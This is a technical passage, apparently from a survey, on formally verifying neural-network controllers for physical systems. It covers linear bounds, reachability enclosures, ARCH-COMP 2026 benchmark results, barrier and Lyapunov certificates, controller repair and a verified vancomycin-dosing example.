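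Plant equations often multiply a sine or cosine by another variable, as in v cos θ. A verifier can enclose the cosine first and then the product, or enclose the whole two-variable function at once on a grid. Akinwande and colleagues compared these options on a model of a car, without splitting any pieces. Separate enclosures gave a set of possible states 3.3 times smaller in volume, but took about 88 seconds instead of 12. Their tool, CLIPPER, uses the faster option and refines the result where necessary.

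### Linear bounds for sigmoid and tanh

CROWN's backward calculation works for any activation function that can be bounded by a line above and a line below. The sigmoid and tanh curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If a node's input stays on one side of zero, a chord bounds the curve on one side and a tangent bounds it on the other. If the input can have either sign, the chord crosses the curve. In that case, Vertovec and colleagues bound the sigmoid with two lines parallel to the chord, one touching the curve from above and the other from below.

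For tanh with inputs between −2 and 2, this gives the lines 0.48z + 0.28 and 0.48z − 0.28. The verifier can then bound the node's output only to within 0.57, more than a quarter of the full range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range at zero reduces the gap to 0.28, because the chord can now serve as one of the lines. Splitting both halves again, at −1 and 1, reduces it to 0.08.

Verifiers that encode each neuron exactly as a mixed-integer program would lose that exactness if they used these lines. Two such tools in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, supported none of the seven test cases with sigmoid or tanh controllers.

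### Measured times

Vertovec and colleagues compared linear bounds with dReal on six systems with two to four state variables. Three of the systems have sines or exponentials in their equations. Both methods checked the same networks, which use tanh and represent barrier functions.

| Layer sizes | Linear bounds | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 seconds | 1,432 | 635 seconds |
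| 64, 64 | 5.83 seconds | 3,554 | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25 seconds | 25,446 | Timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 seconds | 9,142 | Timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 seconds | 4,608 | – |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 seconds | 3,026,098 | – |

Linear bounds were more than 300 times faster than dReal where dReal finished. The table has no dReal times for the last two systems. Some of the advantage comes from hardware, because the linear-bound method processed many regions at once on a graphics processor, although an old one with 6 gigabytes of memory. Li and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of solvers such as dReal to their limited use of GPUs and parallel computation, whereas α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of regions simultaneously. The test does not separate the effect of hardware from the benefit of sloping lines. The number of regions shows that network size is not the main difficulty, and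 the slowest run took almost 15 times as long as the run with the largest network.

dReal and similar solvers still have a place when the system is small or the formula contains a lot of logic. Hu and colleagues used an interval-based SMT solver in 2026 to check tanh controllers together with stability certificates, over a bounded domain that leaves out a small ball around the target state.

Akinwande and colleagues tested tools that combine enclosures of the plant with bounds on the controller. CROWN-Reach encloses the plant with polynomials and the controller with linear bounds, while CORA uses curved sets for both. These are their results for sigmoid and tanh controllers over 10 to 40 steps, or 50 for the quadrotor. A dash means the tool reached no conclusion.

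| System | State variables | Controller | CLIPPER | CROWN-Reach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | Sigmoid, 3 layers of 20 | 0.3 s | 0.8 s | 17.3 s |
| Same cart | 4 | ReLU, 3 layers of 20, tanh output | 0.1 s | 0.7 s | 1.4 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | Sigmoid, 3 layers of 64 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s | – |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | ReLU, 2 layers of 64, tanh output | 865 s | – | 265 s |
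| Same robot, robust training | 4 | ReLU, 2 layers of 64, tanh output | 106 s | – | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Tanh, 2 layers of 256 | – | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Sigmoid, 3 layers of 64 | – | – | – |

The properties of the two cart controllers are false, so those times are for calculating the possible states, not for a proof. The robot's two networks are the same size, but both CLIPPER and CORA were much faster on the one whose training included deliberately difficult inputs.

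The spacecraft's equations of motion are linear, so curvature in the plant cannot explain why every tool failed on that benchmark. Across the whole set of benchmarks, however, the plant was CLIPPER's main source of error. CLIPPER can split either the plant's enclosures or the controller's neurons, whichever it estimates will tighten the bounds more, and it never split a neuron.

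## Controller and plant over a fixed number of steps

The clamped controller's command never exceeds 1, but this alone does not keep the vehicle near the centre of its lane. The vehicle's deviation from the centre depends on all earlier commands and disturbances, so bounding it requires a formula that covers several steps of the closed loop.

### Unrolling the loop

An engineer can write such a formula by copying the constraints of controller and plant once per step, a technique known as unrolling. For k steps of the clamped loop, the copies are:

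uₜ = clamp(xₜ), |wₜ| ≤ 0.1, xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.5uₜ + wₜ, for t = 0, 1, …, k − 1

The engineer adds the starting states, such as |x₀| ≤ 1, and the negated bound, which is now an "or" over all the steps:

|x₁| > 2 or |x₂| > 2 or … or |xₖ| > 2

A solution now consists of a starting state and one disturbance per step, so the whole trajectory can be replayed. Li and colleagues consider a single constraint system like this the natural formulation, and cite work that applies general solvers such as Z3 and dReal to it.

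Whether the formula is satisfiable can depend on the number of copies. Suppose the disturbance can reach 0.101 and the deviation starts anywhere between −1.996 and 1.996. The formula is then unsatisfiable with eight copies but satisfiable with nine. A constant disturbance of 0.101 moves the deviation from 1.996 to about 1.9993 after eight steps and 2.0002 after nine. The controller is already at its largest command, and any distance above 1.995 grows by a fifth at every step.

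The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, but the number of case combinations grows exponentially. The clamp has three branches, so ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of branches. A common cruise-control benchmark has a network of 100 ReLUs and runs for 50 steps. Its unrolled formula has 5,000 ReLUs, more than 10,000 real variables, and 100 squared speeds from the air drag on two cars. Bound tightening can determine in advance whether many of the ReLUs are active or inactive, but the formula is still far larger than the formula for a single ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs.

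### Carrying an enclosure forward

Most closed-loop verifiers avoid this growth by processing one step at a time. They start with the set of initial states and calculate an enclosure, a set that contains every state the loop can reach after one step. They then repeat the calculation from each new enclosure. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the bound holds over the whole horizon. The number of set calculations grows linearly with the number of steps.

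However, an enclosure usually contains states that the loop cannot reach, and the next enclosure also covers their successors, so the excess can grow from step to step. In the clamped loop with the original disturbance limit of 0.1, suppose a verifier uses only the bounds [−2, 2] for x and [−1, 1] for u. The largest value of 1.2x − 0.5u + w is then 2.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3, so the next interval is [−3, 3]. The one after that is [−4.2, 4.2], and after ten steps the interval reaches almost 28 on either side. The true deviation never leaves [−2, 2]. The excess arises because the calculation combines x = 2 with u = −1, a command that the controller never gives at that deviation.

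A zonotope prevents this by recording how quantities depend on each other. It writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, where every symbol can take any value from −1 to 1. For the clamped loop, let

x = 2ε₁, u = (2/3)x + (1/3)ε₂, w = 0.1ε₃

The expression for u is valid because the clamp never differs from 2x/3 by more than 1/3 when x is between −2 and 2. Substituting it into the plant equation gives:

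x′ = (13/15)x − (1/6)ε₂ + 0.1ε₃

The largest value is 26/15 + 1/6 + 1/10 = 2, so the next deviation stays within [−2, 2], and the same calculation works at every later step. This zonotope allows commands up to 5/3, well above the true limit of 1, but it still gives a tighter bound than the exact interval for u because it preserves how u rises with x.

Other enclosures keep more detail. A star set has the same form as a zonotope, but its symbols must also satisfy linear constraints, so it can represent one side of a ReLU exactly. A polynomial zonotope allows products of symbols, which lets it describe curved sets. A Taylor model represents the state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

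With several state variables, enclosing the reachable states in a box at each step makes the bounds too loose, even if each step's calculation is exact. If the plant rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is about 1.41 times as wide. Eight such rotations return the square to where it began, but a verifier that draws a new box each time ends up with one 16 times as wide. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

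Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, calculated the states from which a rover with a ReLU controller and errors in its position estimate could hit an obstacle. They did this once with the verifier NNV and once with their own grid-based method. NNV used star sets for the network and zonotopes for the plant, but enclosed the result in a box at every step. Its set was 1.86 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Their grid had 100 points for each of three state variables, a million in total. A grid of the same density for the twelve variables of a quadrotor would need 10²⁴ points.

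### ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify systems in continuous time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's results for neural network controllers, with four tools and twelve benchmarks. All four tools carry enclosures of the reachable states forward in time. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, immrax uses intervals and polytopes, and CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach encloses the network's outputs with zonotopes.

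In the cruise-control benchmark, one car is 79 to 100 metres behind another when the front car starts to brake. The network sets the rear car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does.

VerticalCAS is related to ACAS Xu and advises pilots to climb or descend. It consists of nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory, with 100 hidden nodes each. At the start, the aircraft is about 130 feet above an intruder and descending towards it. The vertical distance between them must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses.

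All the tools fixed the pilot's behaviour instead of checking every choice. They used either the middle acceleration or the worst one, which brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. With the middle acceleration, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the bound for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations for 25.5 and 28.5. With the worst acceleration, which only CORA and CROWN-Reach tried, the bound held only for 19.5. Each run took less than 0.4 seconds.

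The proof for the "worst" acceleration does not cover every pilot, because a choice that looks better now may lead to a different advisory later. With up to three accelerations per step, ten steps allow up to 59,049 sequences. An unrolled formula could express these choices as an "or" in each step's copy, and the rest of the benchmark needs only linear constraints and case splits.

The table gives results for the other benchmarks. A dash means that the tool has no listed result.

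| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.1 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | Proved, 9.0 s | Proved, 2.9 s | – | Proved, 66 s |
| Same cart, sigmoid controller | 4 | Proved, 4.7 s | Proved, 7.1 s | Proved, 0.04 s | Proved, 0.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | Proved, 8.0 s | Proved, 10.5 s | – | Proved, 7.1 s |
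| Single pendulum | 2 | Proved, 4.1 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Violated, 0.03 s | Proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | – | Proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | Violated, 5.6 s | Violated, 1.2 s | – | Violated, 0.4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | Violated, 6.8 s | Violated, 6.1 s | – | Violated, 1.9 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | Proved, 5.2 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Unclear | Proved, 7.2 s |
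| Quadrotor | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | – | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | – | Unknown |
| Same robot, robust training | 4 | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | Unknown | – | – |

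For the attitude benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in one place and as a proof in another.

The tools often reduced drift by splitting the starting set, since smaller sets produce smaller errors. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower. Frequent control steps make drift worse. The controller for the balanced pole acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps.

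Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of spacecraft docking to its nonlinear property, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. Drift is probably part of the problem too, because CORA's enclosure grew out of control over the 40 seconds even though simulated trajectories looked stable.

The results for the single pendulum disagree because they concern different models of the control loop. In the official benchmark, the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between, and three tools proved the property for that loop. The immrax analysis used a controller that reacts continuously and found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues also found the property false after replacing the plant's differential equation with discrete steps of x + f(x)Δt. Unrolled formulas often use such steps, but a proof about the discrete steps applies to the continuous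 plant only if the formula also allows for the approximation error and the plant's behavior between steps.

### One problem for network and plant

Mixed-integer programming can keep all the steps in one problem when the plant is nonlinear. OvertPoly, one of the mixed-integer tools that Akinwande and colleagues compared with CLIPPER, encodes the whole horizon as a single program for an optimiser. Binary variables select the state of each ReLU and the straight pieces that enclose each curve in the plant's equations.

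CLIPPER also treats the whole horizon as one problem but solves it with linear bounds and branch and bound:

1. Carry boxes forward through all the steps to find a range for every variable.
2. If a box is too wide to prove the property, enclose every curve and activation function between lines that are valid on those ranges. Then carry linear bounds backwards from the step in question to the starting state and disturbances.
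3. If the result is still inconclusive, split the range of a state variable or a neuron's input and repeat the calculation for each part.

The second stage keeps the relations between variables, which boxes discard. In the cruise-control problem, for example, a box can combine the shortest distance in one trajectory with the highest speed in another.

CLIPPER can also split on the state at an intermediate step, for example on whether the speed at step 15 is above or below some value. In a test on two systems with 96 pieces each, this gave final enclosures 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25% longer.

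These are the times for three properties that CLIPPER, two mixed-integer tools and CORA all proved, with every plant converted to discrete time:

| System | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 0.5 s | 12 s | 111 s | 60 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 20 | 0.7 s | 562 s | 984 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 50 | 79 s | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | 13 s |

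Linear bounds clearly beat the mixed-integer programs here, but a joint encoding does not always beat stepwise enclosures. CORA was faster on the unicycle, probably because the vehicle's turns rotate the set of possible states and CLIPPER reports that set as a box aligned with the axes. The times are also sensitive to the set-up. CORA took 60 seconds for cruise control in this comparison but 3 seconds in the competition, where the plant ran in continuous time.

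### Where the horizon ends

A proof over k steps covers the first k steps of every trajectory that starts in the chosen set and is subject only to disturbances the model allows.

In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front is still travelling at about 23 metres per second and braking when the five seconds end, so the proof does not show that the following car can stop in time. The VerticalCAS window ends 15 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, so a violation within the window is not yet a near mid-air collision, and a proof does not show that the aircraft will pass each other safely.

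A fixed horizon is enough if the task ends within it, as when an emergency stop brings the car to rest. For a controller that runs indefinitely, the engineer needs an inductive invariant instead.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

If a proof fails, changing the last command before the violation may not help. In the clamped loop with a disturbance of 0.101, a deviation of 1.996 is still within the bound, but no command between −1 and 1 can keep it there against the worst disturbance. Such states form the losing set. A repair has to keep the loop out of this set, which may require a change many steps before the violation.

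Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present a method, ReachECO, that searches for these earlier changes. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and give one fixed command in each:

1. Carry boxes forward until one of them might become unsafe or enter the known part of the losing set.
2. Try other commands for that box. If none is safe, go back one step and look for commands that keep the loop safe for one step longer. Continue backwards as far as necessary.
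3. Choose one command for each cell so that all the repairs found so far work together, staying close to the original controller.
4. Verify the changed controller again from the earliest step that the change affects.

If the search reaches the starting states without finding a repair, the method returns "unknown".

The method infers violations from failed enclosures, so it may repair some that do not exist. A car controller showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but its enclosure touched an unsafe state after three steps. ReachECO changed the commands in 39 cells within 42 seconds, and verification then succeeded. The original controller may have had a rare fault, or the enclosure may have been too loose.

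On a spacecraft docking task, Kresse and colleagues repaired three controllers and verified them up to the point of docking. The one with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. These controllers differ from the tanh network in the ARCH-COMP benchmark, so the result does not verify that network.

They also repaired five cruise controllers in a simpler setting, where the car in front drives at constant speed and the only requirement is to avoid a collision. Repair took about 19 seconds per controller and changed about 13% of the cells when it was given only the unsafe states and full braking as the alternative command. Given the exact losing set instead, it took about 2 seconds and changed 8%. For comparison, they retrained ordinary networks for the same task with a method that penalises unsafe behaviour, and none of those controllers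 was safe in every simulated run. For all five repaired controllers, the enclosures stopped growing within 200 steps. Once a step adds no new states, later steps cannot add any, so these proofs hold for all time.

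## Safety for all time: invariants, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. A loop that starts in the set is still there after one step, therefore after two, and so on. If the set contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe for all time, even though the proof only has to consider one step.

To check a proposed set, the solver needs only one copy of controller and plant:

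x is in the set, x′ is a possible next state, and x′ is not in the set

"Unsatisfiable" means that no step leaves the set. Two simpler queries confirm that every starting state is inside and every unsafe state outside.

### The verdict on the clamped loop

The solver has already found that no step of the clamped loop leads out of |x| ≤ 2, so a vehicle that starts within 2 of the lane centre stays within 2 for ever. In the worst case, x = 2 with w = 0.1, the next deviation is exactly 2.

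No controller with the same command limit could protect a wider range. When the deviation x is above 2, the worst disturbance makes the next deviation at least 1.2x − 0.4 even at full command, and this bound is larger than x.

At x = 2.6 the controller cannot recover the vehicle, even without a disturbance. The next deviation is 1.2 · 2.6 − 0.5 = 2.62, then 2.644, then about 2.673. The distance above 2.5 grows by a fifth at every step, so the deviation is about 6.3 after 20 steps and 26 after 30. The command stays at 1, so the output bound |u| ≤ 1 holds even as the vehicle leaves its lane. A tighter output bound can even reduce safety, because if the engineer lowers the command limit to 0.9, the range that the controller can protect shrinks from 2 to 1.75.

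A bound can also be true without being inductive. Suppose the vehicle starts within 1 of the centre and the engineer claims |x| ≤ 2.5. The claim is true, but the one-step query returns x = 2.5 and x′ = 2.6. The loop can never reach 2.5 from its starting states, so this counterexample shows that the bound is not inductive, but not that it is false. The engineer can instead prove |x| ≤ 2, which is inductive and implies the claim. Similarly, a disturbance limit of 0.101 stops [−2, 2] from being invariant, but [−1.995, 1.995] still is, so a vehicle that starts within 1 still never passes 2.

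A δ-solver may never prove that [−2, 2] is invariant, because that set has no margin. The interval [−1, 1] is also invariant, and every step from it ends within [−0.8, 0.8]. That leaves a margin of 0.2, so a δ-solver can prove that the interval is invariant. This is enough for a vehicle that starts in [−1, 1].

### Barrier functions

With several state variables, invariant sets usually have curved boundaries, and engineers describe them with a function. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

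- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x′) ≥ 0 at every possible next state x′.

The states with B(x) ≥ 0 then form an inductive invariant. For the clamp, B(x) = 2 − |x| works. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this function is a small ReLU network, and the whole check stays within linear real arithmetic.

In continuous time there is no next state, so the last condition concerns the rate at which B changes. If the closed loop moves according to ẋ = f(x, π(x)), that rate is Ḃ = ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)), where ∇B lists the slopes of B in each direction. Li and colleagues require, for some α > 0:

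Ḃ ≥ −αB wherever B ≥ 0

B is zero on the boundary, so it must not fall there. Further inside, it may fall no faster than α times its value. With α = 1, B may fall at a rate of up to 3 where it equals 3 and up to 0.1 where it equals 0.1, so it never gets below zero.

This condition is harder to check than a bound on a network's output. If B is a neural network, the formula multiplies the network's slopes by the plant's equations. The chain rule expresses the slopes as a product of matrices, one per layer. Vertovec and colleagues work through the layers and bound each multiplication with McCormick's constraints, which gives linear bounds on the slopes.

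Their work concerns control barrier functions, which have to meet a weaker condition than the one above. At every state in the set, at least one permitted command must keep B from falling too fast. If the plant's equations are linear in the command, the best command is at a corner of the permitted range, so the verifier need only check the corners. Such a proof shows that a safe command exists, but it doesn't show that the installed controller chooses it. In the lane example, 2 − |x| would pass even if the installed controller always steered the wrong way. The engineer must still verify the controller or add a safety filter, a program that overrides any command violating the condition.

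### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function proves that the state never enters the unsafe region, and a Lyapunov function V also proves that it converges to the equilibrium, the state where the plant should settle. V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every trajectory.

| | Barrier function B | Lyapunov function V |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The loop never becomes unsafe | The loop converges to the equilibrium |
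| Sign | B ≥ 0 at the start, B < 0 where unsafe | V = 0 at the equilibrium, V > 0 elsewhere |
| Discrete time | B(x) ≥ 0 implies B(x′) ≥ 0 | V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with 0 < κ < 1 |
| Continuous time | Ḃ ≥ −αB where B ≥ 0 | V̇ ≤ −κV, with κ > 0 |

A Lyapunov function V also gives safety bounds. V never increases along a trajectory, so for any level ρ, the states with V(x) ≤ ρ form an invariant set, as long as the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout that set.

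For the clamp without disturbance, we can take V(x) = |x|. The next deviation is 0.7x in the middle branch and 1.2x − 0.5 for x ≥ 1. When |x| ≤ 2, V falls by at least 5% per step, so the deviation halves within 14 steps. V still falls when |x| is between 2 and 2.5, but the vehicle's deviation stays constant at |x| = 2.5, and V rises beyond that.

A lasting disturbance prevents convergence to zero, but Li and colleagues give a condition for this case too. Suppose the disturbance can add at most v to V in one step, while V otherwise falls by at least a fraction κ. If V starts at or below ρ, it stays there for ever when v/κ ≤ ρ, because at level ρ the fall is at least as large as the increase. In the clamped loop, v = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, so the smallest ρ that meets the condition is 2, the same bound as before.

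A practical obstacle is that α,β-CROWN checks conditions over boxes, while the invariant sets of V can have any shape. Requiring V to fall over a whole box is often too strict. On [−3, 3], for example, the clamp fails at x = 2.8, although V proves everything the engineer needs within 2. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier prove the following for every x in the box:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and x′ is still in the box

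The requirement on x′ matters when the box cuts off part of the set. Without it, the state could jump out of the box to a point where the verifier hasn't checked that V decreases. In continuous time, the verifier instead checks that the motion points inwards wherever the set meets a face of the box.

### A learner and a solver

Checking a barrier or Lyapunov function is a solver's job, but somebody has to supply one. A common approach, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, lets a learner propose functions and a solver criticise them. Hu and colleagues train a controller and a Lyapunov function together in this way:

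1. Draw sample states and train both networks, with a penalty for every sample that violates a condition.
2. Look for further violations with fast, incomplete methods such as gradient steps. Add any that turn up to the samples and train again.
3. When the fast search finds nothing, ask the solver to check the whole domain.
4. If the solver returns a possible violation, add sample states near it and go back to step 1. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", stop.

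The clamp is a minimal example of the loop. If the learner proposes B(x) = c − |x|, it has only c to choose. For c = 2.5 the solver returns a step from 2.5 to 2.6, and for c = 2.2 it returns one from 2.2 to 2.24. For c = 1.8 the largest deviation after one step is 1.76, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the search ends.

The proof depends only on the solver's last answer. Training can be haphazard, because a bad candidate only wastes time. However, the loop is not guaranteed to stop, and a failed search does not show that the controller is unsafe.

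Much therefore depends on how the Lyapunov function is trained. Hu and colleagues first train it to resemble a multiple of the squared distance from the equilibrium. According to Li and colleagues, counterexample loops typically need specially designed starting points of this kind and can still produce networks that are hard to verify. They describe an alternative, certified training, which uses the verifier's linear bounds as the training target. Gradient descent can improve these bounds because they vary smoothly enough with the network's weights. Training then improves a guaranteed bound over whole boxes instead of the values at single points, and splits boxes where the bound remains too weak. For a quadrotor model restricted to two dimensions, verification was five times faster after certified training than after a counterexample loop.

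### The hole around the equilibrium

Near the equilibrium, every solver that works with tolerances or intervals runs into trouble, because V and V̇ both approach zero there. Consider the one-variable loop ẋ = −x + x² with V(x) = x². The rate is

V̇ = 2x(−x + x²) = −2x² + 2x³

which is negative for every x below 1 except 0. To prove this, a solver looks for a state with V̇ ≥ 0. A δ-solver with δ = 10⁻⁴ may accept V̇ ≥ −10⁻⁴ instead, and every x within about 0.007 of zero satisfies that. A smaller δ shrinks the region of false alarms but never removes it.

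Hu and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the solver's query and analyse it by linearisation. In the example, the linear part of the motion, −x, contributes −2x² to V̇. The remainder, x², contributes at most 2|x|³ in size, which is smaller than 2x² whenever x is nonzero and |x| is below 1. If the solver has shown that V falls outside a ball of radius 0.1, this calculation shows that V also falls inside it, except at the equilibrium itself.

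With more variables, the linear part is a matrix. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, the linear part alone is stable, and a semidefinite program finds a quadratic function that decreases along its trajectories. Near the equilibrium, this decrease shrinks with the square of the distance to it, while the remainder's effect shrinks with the cube, so the function also decreases along the true system's trajectories close enough to the equilibrium. Hu and colleagues use this to calculate a threshold for the size of the excluded ball. If the ball is smaller than the threshold, every trajectory that enters it converges to the equilibrium.

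They tested the method on two plants with three state variables each. The controller and the Lyapunov function each had one hidden layer of 80 tanh nodes. One plant is the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. The other is an iron ball that hangs below an electromagnet, with a target air gap of 7 millimetres. In both cases dReal proved the conditions outside the ball around the equilibrium, with δ = 10⁻⁴. For the magnet, this gives a safety bound, because any level set of V that fits in the verified domain keeps the gap within 1.5 millimetres of its target.

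The proof inside the ball is weaker. The threshold depends on the largest second derivatives of the motion, which Hu and colleagues estimate from dense samples rather than bound. In units where the domain extends from −1 to 1, the Lorenz ball has a radius of 0.1 and the threshold is 0.83, so the proof would still hold if the derivatives were underestimated eightfold. For the magnet, the radius is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.062, so the proof would hold only if they were underestimated by a factor of no more than about 1.5. The samples also come from inside the excluded ball, but the proof can need the estimate to hold slightly outside it. Interval arithmetic could replace the estimate with a guaranteed bound.

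Li and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a weaker property in continuous time. They exclude a small inner level set of V from their condition and show that trajectories enter this set in finite time and never leave. This is enough for most safety bounds. For example, a vehicle that stays within a centimetre of the lane centre does not need to converge to it.

### Proving an envelope instead of a controller

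The methods so far put controller and plant into one query. The alternative is to settle the plant first, by working out which commands are safe in each state. In the lane example, a command u keeps the next deviation within 2 for every permitted disturbance exactly when

2.4x − 3.8 ≤ u ≤ 2.4x + 3.8

This is a control envelope. Any controller keeps [−2, 2] invariant if its command stays inside the envelope for every x in that range. Checking whether a network meets this condition is a linear problem that involves only the network. The clamp passes the check, and so does the gentler controller u = x/2, with no new argument about the plant. The plain bound |u| ≤ 1 is not enough, because it ignores the state and so permits u = −1 at x = 2, which is outside the envelope.

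Real envelopes need proofs about differential equations, and differential dynamic logic is a formal language for writing them. It describes programs that issue commands at discrete moments while a plant evolves continuously between them. The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks proofs written in the logic. Proofs in this logic can establish invariants for all time, even when the equations have no known closed-form solution.

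VerSAILLE, a method by Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, connects this logic to network verifiers. As *Vancomycert* summarises it, the engineer proves an envelope safe in KeYmaera X, VerSAILLE derives a specification for the network from it, and any network that meets the specification inherits the guarantee for all time. Teuber and colleagues demonstrated the method on benchmarks for airborne collision avoidance. The VerticalCAS proofs in ARCH-COMP, by contrast, cover only ten steps.

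Because the proof about the plant is separate from the network check, an engineer who retrains the network can keep the proof and repeat only the check. However, the envelope determines which arithmetic the check needs. If the envelope involves a stopping distance, the network's specification contains the squared speed v², and a purely linear verifier cannot decide it without a relaxation.

### Vancomycert: a drug-dosing controller

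*Vancomycert* applies a similar division to vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Every 12 hours, a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 ReLUs, chooses a dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration in the blood must never exceed a bound C.

After a single dose, the concentration rises while the body absorbs the drug and then falls as the body eliminates it. The curve contains exponentials, but its height is proportional to the dose, so its peak is K times the dose for some constant K. If the body absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour and eliminates it at 0.1 per hour, for example, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours, and K is 0.77 divided by the volume in which the drug spreads. The condition on the network is then

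c + K · dose(c) ≤ C

where c is the concentration just before the dose. All the exponentials are inside K, which is a fixed number for a given patient, so the condition is linear in the network's input and output.

The proof for all time is by induction over doses. Suppose the concentration is at most C when the next dose is due, and the previous dose has already peaked. The older drug can then only decline, and the new dose adds at most K times its size, so the total stays at or below C until the following dose. The proof requires the dosing interval to be at least as long as the time to peak.

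The verification is divided among several tools. Vehicle is a language for network specifications. It translates the same specification into queries for Marabou and statements for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq.

| Statement | Where it is settled |
|---|---|
| If every dose meets the linear condition and none is negative, the concentration never exceeds C, for any number of doses | Rocq |
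| The network's doses meet the condition over the permitted range of patients | Marabou, through Vehicle |
| The network never proposes a negative dose | Marabou, through Vehicle |
| The patient's constants are positive, and the absorption and elimination rates differ | Vehicle, by direct calculation |
| The rounded numbers in K enclose the true exponentials | Outside Vehicle, which leaves the check to the proof assistant |

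Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom without rechecking it, so the conclusion is only as reliable as both tools and the translation between them.

Strict inequalities complicate the join because Marabou cannot handle them, and Vehicle produces one whenever it negates a "≤". The specification therefore splits the condition in two. A strict version must hold up to 99% of C, and above that the dose must be smaller than a tiny ε. The proof counts such a small dose as no dose, so the deployed software would have to discard it too.

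The theorem's total counts only the drug from the controller's doses, although a patient may start treatment with some already in the blood. The same argument should extend to this initial amount, because it only declines and the condition on the first dose leaves room for it. The theorem's condition also covers only overdoses, so a network that gave every patient almost none of the drug would satisfy it.

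### Finding an invariant, and the cost of more variables

No algorithm can find an invariant whenever one is needed. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a network of nodes with clamped outputs can simulate any computer program if the network's outputs feed back into its inputs. A closed loop with a ReLU controller and a linear plant can have this form, so deciding whether such a loop ever reaches an unsafe state is as hard as deciding whether a program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. Every query about a fixed number of steps of the same loop is decidable, so the difficulty comes entirely from requiring safety for all time.

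In practice, engineers fix a family of functions and search within it. Sum-of-squares methods can search over polynomials, but the right degree is hard to guess. Vertovec and colleagues cite a two-variable plant with quadratic equations for which earlier work found no barrier function of this type below degree 6. These methods also generally require a polynomial plant. Neural networks can represent more shapes and handle more kinds of plants, but verifying them becomes the bottleneck.

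Verification takes longer as the network grows and as the number of state variables increases, and the second problem is harder to avoid. In the comparison that Vertovec and colleagues made with dReal, no system had more than four state variables, yet the method using linear bounds took about 36 minutes on the hardest one. The safety certificates in the 2026 network verification competition had at most six variables. The twelve-variable quadrotor in ARCH-COMP has proofs only for a fixed time horizon.

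An invariant that involves only a small part of the state avoids much of this work. In *Vancomycert*, temperature and white cell count have their own differential equations, but the safety proof doesn't use them. The condition on the dose holds for every temperature and cell count in the permitted range, so the induction only has to track the concentration.

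## Rounding errors, solver bugs and checkable proofs

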